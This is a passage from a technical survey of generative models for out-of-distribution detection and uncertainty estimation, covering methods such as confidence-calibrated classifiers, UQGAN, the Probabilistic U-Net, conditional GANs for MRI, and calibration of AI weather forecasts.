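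Outside medicine, *SAGEGAN* (Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing, 2026) uses a GAN to detect malware. It converts each program into an image whose three colour channels show its bytes, how unusual each byte is given the previous one, and how random the file is overall. An encoder produces a separate code for each of the generator's seven layers, and the detection score combines the reconstruction error with the discriminator's output. Trained only on harmless programs, the method reached an AUROC of 0.898 on a collection with malware from 214 families. Adding random noise inside the generator made its images sharper but the detection scores less stable, so the method omits it.

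*Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* (2025) uses several discriminators to detect production faults. Each one learns only to separate normal data from its own generator's output, so one may flag a fault that another misses.

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for some of this work, especially where small details matter. *Applications of Large Models in Medicine* (2025) describes a diffusion method that preserved fine anatomy better than GAN-based methods. Pan and colleagues compared autoencoders, VAEs, f-AnoGAN and diffusion models at finding faulty microscope images, such as those with air bubbles or poor lighting. The diffusion models did best, although the test set contained only 100 acceptable and 48 faulty images.

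Speed has been the main argument for keeping GANs. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists slow generation as a weakness of diffusion models, and Walluscheck and colleagues chose a GAN partly for this reason. The argument is weaker against diffusion-based detectors that do not generate images from pure noise. Pan and colleagues add a fixed amount of noise to an image and use diffusion models to estimate the clean image in a single step, which they found much faster and no less accurate.

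In retinal imaging, GAN-based detectors compete with methods built on pretrained networks. The studies that Wittmann and colleagues select as most relevant for OCT include no diffusion models but several of these methods. Some compare a scan's features with stored features from healthy scans. Others train a second network to match a pretrained one on healthy scans and flag regions where their outputs differ.

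## Generated examples that teach a classifier to be unsure

The vision transformer that beat f-AnoGAN on retinal scans got most of its accuracy from training on scans with artificial defects. A generative model can produce such examples automatically during training to teach a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs.

### A joint objective for three networks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, train a classifier $P_\theta$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ together:

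$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{fam}}[-\log P_\theta(y|x)]}_{\text{classification}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\Vert P_\theta(y|x))\big]}_{\text{uniformity penalty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{fam}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]}_{\text{GAN}}$$

Here $U$ gives every class the same probability, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With two classes, the penalty is 0 for a 50/50 prediction, 0.51 for 90/10 and 1.61 for 99/1. After training, the detector flags inputs whose highest class probability is low.

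The generator lowers the penalty and the GAN term at the same time. The penalty discourages it from producing inputs that the classifier labels confidently, which keeps it out of the middle of each class. The GAN term discourages inputs that the discriminator easily recognises as artificial, which keeps it close to the data. The best compromise should be at the edge. Some invented values for two classes and $\beta = 1$ illustrate this:

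| Location of the generated input | $D$ | $\log(1-D)$ | Classifier's answer | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a class | 0.5 | −0.69 | 99/1 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Edge of the familiar data | 0.3 | −0.36 | 60/40 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| Far away | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| Where two classes overlap | 0.5 | −0.69 | 50/50 | 0 | −0.69 |

Examples at the edge of the familiar data meet the generator's objective better than examples in the middle of a class or far from the data, but examples in the overlap between two classes meet it better still. Inputs in the overlap are familiar but ambiguous, so the generator can end up illustrating aleatoric uncertainty instead. The argument also assumes that the classifier is already unsure outside the familiar data, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

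Lee and colleagues first tested the penalty without a generator, using real house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar training examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then tested the full objective:

| AUROC, CIFAR-10 familiar | Ordinary classifier | Penalty on house numbers | Penalty on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.466 | 0.999 | 0.668 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.396 | 0.318 | 0.720 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.407 | 0.348 | 0.751 |

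Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as unfamiliar examples made it almost perfect at detecting house numbers but worse at detecting other objects and scenes. When the two datasets were swapped, the gain extended to other kinds of images. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar examples scored at least 0.999 at detecting TinyImageNet, LSUN and random noise. Photographs are more varied than house numbers, so they probably represent other images better.

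The generated images helped on all three datasets, and classification accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4%. But Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, so the method depended on real unfamiliar examples, as OpenGAN does. The ordinary classifier was also unusually poor. AlexNet, a different network, scored 0.592 on TinyImageNet without any penalty, so the weak baseline may explain part of the gain.

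### How much of the edge the generator covers

Lee and colleagues had shown generated points tracing the edge of two clusters in two dimensions. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, object that the classifier in this demonstration had already been trained on artificial points outside the clusters, so its output could guide the generator to the edge. When they trained all three networks from scratch on similar data, the generated points lay near the clusters but covered only part of the edge, even after much tuning.

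This is not surprising, because nothing in the objective rewards variety. Lee and colleagues had tried an extra term that penalises similarity between generated images. It raised the three AUROCs for CIFAR-10 to 0.695, 0.784 and 0.807, which suggests that poor coverage had been limiting detection.

Even complete coverage may not be enough. Vernekar and colleagues placed training points by hand all the way around both clusters, and the classifier was still highly confident at many points further out. The penalty makes the logits equal at the edge, but the gaps between them can grow with distance beyond it, as in any ReLU network.

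Vernekar and colleagues recommend giving the classifier an extra "reject" class for the generated examples. If the reject logit dominates far from the data in every direction, the classifier becomes more confident that an input is unfamiliar as the input moves away from the data. This worked in their two-dimensional tests, but they cannot guarantee it in general.

Lee and colleagues had found that a reject class performed worse than the uniformity penalty. With house numbers as the unfamiliar training examples, its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.052, compared with 0.318 for the penalty. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar examples did not follow the edge of the familiar data closely. That is plausible, since house numbers hardly surround CIFAR-10 photographs, but it also means that a reject class depends heavily on good coverage.

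Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the generator's goal. Their generator produces unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier is confident, and the classifier then learns to be unsure about them. This targets the classifier's mistakes directly, but Vernekar and colleagues argue that confidence can still grow without limit farther from the training data.

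### Covering the edge with a VAE

In a follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), Vernekar's team replaced the GAN with a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder also receive the class label. They generate two kinds of example. One kind leaves the surface on which the decoder's outputs lie:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v, \qquad J^\top v = 0$$

The columns of the Jacobian $J$ are the directions in which the decoder's output moves when the code changes. The random unit vector $v$ is perpendicular to all of them, and $\beta$ is a random step size between 0.1 and 1. The other kind of example stays on the surface but has an unusual code. For each class, the method fits a Gaussian to the codes, finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them, and decodes random points on its boundary.

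The small VAE decodes $z$ to $(3z, 0)$, so perpendicular steps move an input up or down, while codes of about ±1.96 produce points near (±5.9, 0). These points are meant to represent unfamiliar inputs, but by construction 5% of the training examples have codes further from zero. The classifier may therefore learn to reject some rare but familiar inputs.

The classifier, with a reject class, did much better than Lee and colleagues' method when clothing images from Fashion-MNIST were familiar:

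| AUROC, Fashion-MNIST familiar | Ordinary classifier | GAN examples, uniformity penalty | VAE examples, reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.987 |
| NotMNIST (printed letters) | 0.689 | 0.737 | 0.997 |

The gain carried over to digits and letters, even though the generated examples were distorted clothing. It was smaller for clothing classes left out of training, where the AUROC rose from 0.895 to 0.925. The comparison changes both the generator and the way the classifier uses the generated examples, so it cannot show which change mattered more.

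Covering the whole edge this way could require many generated examples, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a code of 8 numbers leaves 776 independent directions off the surface. A few examples per image were enough in these tests, but the tests used only greyscale images, and a small colour photograph would have about 3,000 such directions.

### Evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, combine a VAE with a GAN in a method called GEN. The VAE's encoder turns a training image into a code $z$. A generator then chooses how much Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to add to each number in the code, and the decoder turns $z+\varepsilon$ into a distorted image $\bar{x}$. Two discriminators guide the generator:

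$$\max_G\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D'(z+\varepsilon) + \log(1-D(\bar{x}))\big]$$

$D'$ takes codes as input and $D$ takes images. The generator succeeds if the distorted code looks real but the decoded image does not. The distorted image should therefore share many features with the original but still be distinguishable from real data. Each training image gets its own distortion, which Sensoy and colleagues expect to prevent the mode collapse that can affect a GAN working directly on images.

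The classifier has one output $f_k$ for each class and learns to separate that class from the distorted images. The value $e_k = e^{f_k(x)}$ then approximates how many times denser $x$ is under class $k$ than under the distribution of distorted images. GEN treats this ratio as an amount of evidence, as if it were a count of supporting observations. Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

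$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j$$

A further loss term penalises evidence for the wrong classes.

With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets a probability of 0.1. Evidence of 90 for one class gives it a probability of 0.91. Evidence of 45 for each of two classes gives them 0.46 each, so the prediction is uncertain despite the same total evidence. The ratio $K/S$ is 1 with no evidence and 0.1 in the other two cases, so it could separate a lack of evidence from ambiguity. Sensoy and colleagues instead use the entropy of $\hat{p}$ as their score, which is high both when evidence is lacking and when it is ambiguous. The evidence also has the same weakness as a GAN discriminator, because a ratio of two densities can be large even far from all the training examples, where both densities are tiny.

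They trained on the first five classes of a dataset and treated the other five as unfamiliar. On MNIST, GEN's AUROC was 0.965, close to the 0.966 of Lee and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, GEN had the highest AUROC of the seven methods compared, at 0.775. It classified 83% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 79% for a deep ensemble. In a separate test, networks trained on all ten digits classified printed letters, and GEN's predictions were more uncertain than those of the ensemble and several Bayesian networks.

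### A shield around each class

*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) surrounds each class separately with generated examples. It uses an ordinary autoencoder rather than a VAE because the reconstructions were sharper. The autoencoder also receives the class label and is frozen after training. A conditional GAN then generates codes for each class, and the decoder turns them into images. The GAN loss keeps the codes realistic, while another term rewards images that the classifier classifies as outside the class. For short codes, an extra term spreads the generated codes in different directions around the real ones to address the coverage problem.

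A generated example for "cat" teaches the classifier only that the image is not a cat. It may still be a good example of a dog. The classifier therefore has a separate yes-or-no output for each class. After a correction for the number of classes, let $c_y$ be the probability that the input belongs to class $y$, and let $\pi_y$ be the share of training examples in that class. Then

$$\hat{p}(y|x) = \frac{c_y\,\pi_y}{\sum_{j} c_j\,\pi_j}, \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = 1 - \sum_y c_y\,\hat{p}(y|x)$$

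The entropy of $\hat{p}$ serves as the aleatoric estimate. With two equally common classes, the estimates behave as follows:

| Input | $c_1$, $c_2$ | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear example of class 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Equally likely to be either class | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Unlike both classes | 0.02, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The method does not fully separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a classifier trains only on real data, both outputs should be 0.5 for a perfectly ambiguous input, because half of such inputs belong to each class. The epistemic estimate is then 0.5 however much training data there is. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Oberdiek and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty was low where the classes overlapped, but the formula does not guarantee this.

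In the main experiments, half the classes of each dataset counted as familiar, and the unfamiliar images came from the other half and from several other datasets. Oberdiek and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods and also tested UQGAN with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

| AUROC by familiar dataset | Ordinary classifier | Deep ensemble | Lee and colleagues | GEN | UQGAN | UQGAN with dropout |
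|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.725 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.677 | 0.743 | 0.687 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.808 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.600 | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.950 |

Lee and colleagues' method barely improved on an ordinary classifier here. One likely reason is that Oberdiek and colleagues chose which saved network to use by its accuracy on familiar data, without using unfamiliar images. GEN and UQGAN both did much better on the three harder datasets, so generating examples through an autoencoder's latent space appears worthwhile. UQGAN's advantage over GEN is less certain, because without dropout it was only slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and was behind on Tiny ImageNet. Dropout alone scored only 0.634 on Tiny ImageNet, so the 0.950 came from combining it with UQGAN.

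The results also depend on the mix of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10, the test included about 26,000 images of house numbers but only 5,000 images from the left-out classes, which are probably the hardest to detect. With CIFAR-100, UQGAN did slightly worse than the other GAN-based methods on the left-out classes.

The aleatoric estimate should help identify wrong answers on familiar images. With dropout, its AUROC for this task was 0.892 on CIFAR-10, better than the ensemble's 0.853. The ensemble was better on CIFAR-100 (0.828 against 0.804) and Tiny ImageNet (0.813 against 0.792).

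### Noise instead of a generator

A simpler way to get unfamiliar examples is to add random noise to familiar ones. In 2018, Hafner and colleagues introduced noise contrastive priors, which train a network to give a broad range of answers for noisy inputs. The training examples are the same as for a denoising autoencoder, but the network learns to be unsure about them instead of restoring the originals.

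Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the idea to a VAE's encoder. For a clean image $x$ and its noisy copy $\tilde{x}$, they minimise

$$-\mathrm{ELBO}(x) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde{x})\,\Vert\,N(\mu_x, s^2 I)\big)$$

where $\mu_x$ is the encoder's mean code for the clean image and $s$ is a standard deviation chosen by the user. The encoder thus learns to assign a wide range of codes to a noisy image. The detection score is based on the same KL divergence, not on the likelihood.

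Ran and colleagues report AUROCs of 1.000 for distinguishing digits from clothing and house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, where an ordinary VAE's likelihood scored 0.035 and 0.057. Neither digits nor house numbers appeared in training, so if the results hold, the gain carried over from noise to real images. However, the paper's decision rule labels an input unfamiliar if the divergence is low, while its results describe higher divergences for unfamiliar images. Reversing the score would change an AUROC of 1.000 to 0, so these results need confirmation. Ran and colleagues also acknowledge that Gaussian noise does not capture the characteristics of real unfamiliar data.

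Noise can also make the predictions themselves less accurate. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) compared nine methods on 24 regression datasets and found that noise contrastive priors never gave the most accurate average predictions. They attribute this to the same training signal changing both the prediction and its uncertainty.

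### Pseudo-inputs that raise a decoder's variance

Segonne and colleagues avoid this by training the mean prediction first and then the variance. Training on the data alone doesn't ensure that a network predicts a large variance away from the data, so they create artificial inputs there, called pseudo-inputs. Each one starts at a training example and moves step by step towards lower density under a simple model of the inputs, such as a mixture of Gaussians.

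The variance comes from two networks with positive outputs $a(x)$ and $b(x)$, which describe a distribution over possible noise levels:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y|x] = \underbrace{\frac{b(x)}{a(x)}}_{\text{aleatoric}} \times \underbrace{\frac{a(x)}{a(x)-1}}_{\text{epistemic factor}}$$

If the aleatoric part is 1, the total variance is 1.1 for $a = 11$ and 11 for $a = 1.1$. At the pseudo-inputs, training pulls both outputs towards fixed values that represent high uncertainty. The pseudo-inputs need no target answers, because the mean prediction does not change.

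For a VAE, the pseudo-inputs are latent codes in regions that few training images occupy, and the decoder learns to output a large variance there. Random samples from the decoder were closer to the original images than samples from an ordinary Gaussian VAE. The root mean square error fell from 0.171 to 0.158 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.154 to 0.129 on CIFAR-10. The log likelihood improved on Fashion-MNIST but worsened on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Segonne and colleagues attribute the decline to using one target variance for all pixels and colours.

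A large variance in empty parts of the latent space helps only if the encoder maps unfamiliar images there. In a VAE trained on clothing, the encoder at first gave handwritten digits codes similar to those for clothing, so the decoder produced clothing with its usual confidence. Segonne and colleagues therefore refitted the encoder to the test images. With the decoder's new variance, refitting moved the digits' codes away from the familiar region, and the likelihood then clearly separated digits from clothing. Refitting adds computation for new inputs, whereas Lee and colleagues' classifier needs only its usual single pass.

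### Near-boundary images from large pretrained generators

Generators trained on huge image collections can produce unfamiliar images that are much more realistic than noise or distorted codes. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such generators in a method called SynOOD. A language model that accepts images lists everything in a familiar photograph except its main subject. For a photograph of a panda, the list might include bamboo and a railing. Stable Diffusion, a pretrained diffusion model, then partly redraws the photograph with this list as its prompt.

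Li and colleagues compute a detection score from the logits of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They use the score's gradient to adjust the diffusion model's starting noise three times, so that the image scores as less like the classifier's training data. This removes the subject but keeps the style and setting. In one example, lipsticks became flowers in the same surroundings.

SynOOD uses 50,000 such images to adapt an existing detector, NegLabel. NegLabel uses CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches text, to compare each image with the names of the familiar classes and with about 11,000 "negative" labels for other things. SynOOD trains a small extra layer for the images and adjusts about half of the negative labels, which adds less than 2 milliseconds per image.

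The test datasets differ from the redrawn photographs, so they show how well the gain carries over. ImageNet was the familiar dataset throughout:

| AUROC by unfamiliar dataset | NegLabel | SynOOD |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.955 | 0.958 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.916 | 0.974 |
| Textures | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| OpenOOD, near | 0.755 | 0.776 |
| OpenOOD, far | 0.943 | 0.962 |

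Every score rose, but unevenly. Textures improved considerably, even though the generated images were mostly objects and scenery. The two scene datasets improved by very different amounts. Near-boundary training should help most on the near inputs in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, but the score there rose by only 0.021. Older methods that trained on all of ImageNet scored up to 0.822 on these inputs. SynOOD averaged 0.970 over the first four datasets, only slightly above the 0.967 of AdaNeg, another detector based on CLIP.

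Generated images helped more when they were close to the boundary. When Li and colleagues generated images directly from the negative labels, without starting from familiar photographs, the average AUROC rose only from 0.942 to 0.950. Performance also fell slightly with more than 50,000 images. They attribute this to adjusting so many negative labels that the detector began to miss easier unfamiliar images.

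## Conditional generators that produce a spread of answers

In most of the methods so far, the generative model handles the inputs and a separate network gives the answer. A conditional generator produces the answers itself. Given an input $x$, it produces one answer $y$ for each random code $z$, and the spread of these answers indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

### Four radiologists, one lung scan

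Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, built a conditional VAE that outlines lesions in CT scans of the lungs. Four radiologists had marked each scan, and for some lesions up to three of them outlined nothing. A network that outputs a separate probability for each pixel cannot represent this disagreement. If half the experts outline a lesion, the network gives every pixel there a probability of 50%, and sampling the pixels independently produces speckles that no expert would draw.

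The Probabilistic U-Net adds a latent code of six numbers to a U-Net, a standard network for outlining objects. A "prior net" takes the scan and outputs a Gaussian distribution $p(z|x)$ over codes. During training, a "posterior net" also receives one expert's outline $y$ and outputs a distribution $q(z|x,y)$ over the codes that should produce it. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y)}[-\log p(y|x,z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\Vert\,p(z|x)\big)$$

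The first term makes the code reproduce that expert's outline. The KL term pulls the two distributions together, so over many examples the prior net learns to cover all the outlines that experts draw for similar scans. A new scan needs only the prior net, and each code drawn from it gives one complete outline.

To compare generated outlines $\hat{y}$ with the experts' outlines, Kohl and colleagues use the generalised energy distance:

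$$D^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(\hat{y},y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(\hat{y},\hat{y}')] - \mathbb{E}[d(y,y')]$$

Here $d$ is 1 minus the overlap of two outlines, so it is 1 between a lesion outline and an empty one. Suppose half the experts outline a lesion and half outline nothing. A model that always outlines the lesion scores $2(0.5) - 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A model that outlines it half the time scores $2(0.5) - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, the best possible value.

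With 4, 8 or 16 samples, the Probabilistic U-Net had a lower distance than an ensemble, a network with dropout and a network with several output branches. Kohl and colleagues note that ensemble members train independently and typically miss rare variants. In a second test, they randomly renamed five classes in street photographs at known rates, which gave 32 possible labellings with probabilities from 0.5% to 10.9%. The model reproduced the variants and their frequencies better than the alternatives. The group's follow-up, *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019), uses latent codes at several scales.

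### Why a conditional GAN ignores its random code

Few datasets have several answers for each input. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter, 2022) reconstructs MRI images from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. Many images fit each reduced set of measurements, but the training data contain only one true image for each set. The discriminator therefore never receives two different real images for the same measurements, and training does not reward the generator for varying its output. The generator can learn to ignore $z$, a form of mode collapse that makes the spread far too small.

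An obvious extra loss makes this worse. Suppose one penalises the squared difference between the true image and the average of $P$ generated images. If the true values of a pixel have variance $v$ and the generated values have variance $s^2$, the expected loss is

$$\text{bias}^2 + v + \frac{s^2}{P}$$

With $v = 1$ and $P = 8$, an unbiased generator with the correct variance has a loss of 1.125. A generator that always outputs the mean has a loss of 1, so training favours a generator with no spread.

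Adler and Öktem changed the discriminator to prevent this. For each measurement, it receives either one real and one generated image or two generated images. A generator that ignores $z$ produces two identical images, which are easy to recognise.

Bendel and colleagues reward spread directly, using a loss equal to the absolute error of the averaged image minus $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the generated images. They prove that, for independent Gaussian pixels, a particular $\beta$ gives the correct mean and variance. Pixels in real images are not independent and Gaussian, so they adjust $\beta$ during training. If the generated images have the correct distribution, one image has an expected squared error of $2v$, with $v$ from its own variance and $v$ from the true image's. The average of $P$ images has an expected squared error of $v(1+1/P)$. With $P=8$, averaging should therefore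 reduce the error by a factor of $16/9$, or 2.50 decibels, and $\beta$ needs to rise if the reduction is smaller.

The same rule provides a check on their test results, here with a quarter of the measurements:

| Method | Average spread (millionths of an intensity unit) | Gain from averaging 8 images | Time for 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, squared-error loss | 0.07 | 0.03 dB | 0.217 s |
| GAN, paired discriminator | 3.9 | 1.93 dB | 0.217 s |
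| GAN, spread reward | 3.8 | 2.28 dB | 0.217 s |
| Langevin sampling (related to diffusion) | 5.9 | 1.95 dB | 14 min |

The squared-error loss removed nearly all the spread, as expected from the formula. The other two GANs had almost the same spread, but averaging images reduced the paired version's error less. Its images probably share errors that averaging cannot remove, so its spread is too small for its total error. *pcaGAN* (2024) also trains the generator to match the main directions in which the possible images vary. It did better than earlier conditional GANs and several diffusion models on tasks that included MRI, and was orders of magnitude faster than the diffusion models.

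### Variance within and between generators

Even a perfectly calibrated spread from one generator is missing something. The code $z$ changes from one answer to the next but the network's weights $\theta$ do not, so the spread cannot show how much the answers would change if training had produced different weights. The law of total variance separates the two contributions:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y|x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y|x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y|x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

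Suppose two generators trained on the same data give answers with means of 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The average variance is 1. Each mean lies 1 away from their average of 3, so the variance between the means is also 1, and the total variance is 2. A user with only one generator would see a variance of 1 and miss the disagreement between the two.

Training many diffusion models takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) instead trains one network that turns random noise into the weights of a conditional diffusion model. The method, HyperDM, draws 10 sets of weights and generates 100 answers with each. For CT reconstruction, training took 49 minutes, compared with 441 for an ensemble of ten diffusion models.

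They checked both terms on artificial data, where $y$ is $\sin x$ plus noise. For noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, the aleatoric estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64. The epistemic estimate fell from $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ with 100 training examples to $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ with 800.

Much of that last figure may be sampling noise. The average of $K$ answers has a sampling variance of $\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ is the aleatoric variance. *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging* (2026) points out that this noise inflates the epistemic estimate. Chan and colleagues used 10,000 answers per set of weights in this test, so a noise variance of 0.01 adds about $10^{-6}$, more than half of their smallest estimate. With a variance of 1 and only four answers per generator, sampling noise would add 0.25 even if all the generators were identical.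 Subtracting the aleatoric estimate divided by $K$ from the epistemic estimate corrects for this on average.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a demanding test of conditional generators, because the true answer arrives a few days later. The diffusion model in *GenCast* (2023) generates the weather 12 hours ahead from the two most recent states and feeds its output back in to reach 15 days. Repeating this with new noise gives a set of forecasts. A common measure of their calibration is the spread-skill ratio, which *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) defines for $N$ forecasts as

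$$\mathrm{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{N+1}{N-1}}\;\times\;\frac{\text{spread of the forecasts}}{\text{error of their average}}$$

Both quantities are root mean squares over places and times. A ratio below 1 means the forecasts are too similar. GenCast's ratio was close to 1 from the second or third day onwards, although *FourCastNet 3* (2025) found GenCast's spread mostly too wide. The ratio for the regional diffusion model in *HRRRCast* (2025) averaged only 0.6. Its developers plan to vary the starting weather as well as the diffusion noise.

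Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, use both sources of variance. Their system, FGN, consists of four separately trained networks for the epistemic part, and a random vector of 32 numbers modifies each network's layers for the aleatoric part. It is not a diffusion model and needs only one pass through a network per time step. Training uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for two forecasts $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ of a single value is

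$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\hat{y}_1-y| + |\hat{y}_2-y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|\hat{y}_1-\hat{y}_2|$$

This score is zero if the true value lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer one. It therefore penalizes identical forecasts for every error, and it heavily penalizes forecasts that vary too widely whenever both fall on the same side of the true value. The score discourages collapse without needing a discriminator.

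FGN improved on GenCast's CRPS by 6.5% on average, had a spread-skill ratio close to 1, and produced a forecast eight times faster. A smaller version with a single network still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so most of the improvement did not come from combining four networks.

A good spread-skill ratio does not guarantee correct intervals. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 at one site and 3 at another, but the forecast spread is 3 at the first site and 1 at the second. The ratio over both sites is 1. If the errors are Gaussian, the 90% intervals almost always contain the truth at the first site but do so only 42% of the time at the second, or 71% overall.

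*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) measured this coverage for GenCast and two other leading models and found that the intervals were too narrow in most cases. The paper's correction widens future intervals by $0.9\eta$ after each miss and narrows them by $0.1\eta$ after each hit, where $\eta$ is a chosen step size. One miss then balances nine hits, which keeps long-run coverage near 90%.

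Coverage was worse on days when temperature or rainfall exceeded its historical 95th percentile. This comparison probably makes the forecasts look worse than they are. A forecast that always gives the range from the historical 5th to the 95th percentile has 90% coverage overall but misses all of these days. Low coverage on days selected by their outcome is therefore not enough to show poor calibration.

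Forecasts can also be good for each place separately but wrong for several places together. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to predict sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast. The model had a better CRPS than random historical values at every station, but a worse score on a measure that depends on how the stations vary together. This matters when estimating the chance that several towns flood at once. In an idealised model of the atmosphere, the gap persisted even with the equivalent of 170 years of training data. FGN did 8.7% better than GenCast on regional averages, so some generators handle such dependence better than others, though FGN may still get it wrong.

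### Coverage of whole images

Intervals can be used to check calibration for a temperature but not for an image with thousands of pixels. An alternative is to choose a reference image and measure the share of generated images that are closer to it than the true image is. For a calibrated generator, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But if the reference image never depends on the measurement, a generator that ignores the measurement and produces typical training images also passes this test.

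Remy, Rossellini and colleagues turned this test into a training loss that closes the loophole (*Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, 2026). They used many rules for choosing the reference image, let the choice depend on the measurement, and penalised the deviation under each rule separately so that errors cannot cancel. They proved that, under mild conditions, only the correct distribution has zero loss.

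The new loss was tested on three conditional diffusion models, for MRI, fluid flow and imaging with scattered waves. The original models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on a separate calibration measure, where a calibrated model scores 2/3 and lower values indicate overconfidence. Further standard training did not help. The new loss widened the spread by 15% to 58% and brought all three models into the calibrated range. Training with CRPS or its multivariate version, the energy score, achieved this only for fluid flow.

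The MRI result is less certain. The energy score gave a lower coverage error there, so the two measures disagree. The benefit also depended on using 20 denoising steps, as in training. With 100 or more, the calibration score fell below that of a model without the new loss, which suggests the training had partly compensated for errors specific to the 20-step procedure.

### When limited knowledge widens the spread

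The variance decomposition assumes that each generator's own spread reflects only randomness in the data. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail for continuous flows that generate answers. Suppose two similar inputs have exact answers of 2 and 4. A flow that has not learned to distinguish them may output each value half the time for both inputs. Its answers have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, although the data contain no randomness. This variance is epistemic because more training or data could remove it, but one cannot tell that from a single model's samples.

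For a simplified model of this smoothing, Sharma and colleagues prove that, averaged over inputs,

$$\text{learned variance} \;\ge\; \text{true variance} + (\text{error of the learned mean})^2$$

In the example, both sides equal 1. In their experiments, the extra variance and the squared error had a correlation of 0.85.

The extra spread is useful for prediction. On tasks including robot control and the response of cells to treatments, the flows' intervals had roughly the right coverage until the models began to overfit, and then coverage on new data fell. Overfitting is one possible reason why the diffusion models of Remy and colleagues were overconfident, but their experiments did not test this.

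### What happens on an unfamiliar input

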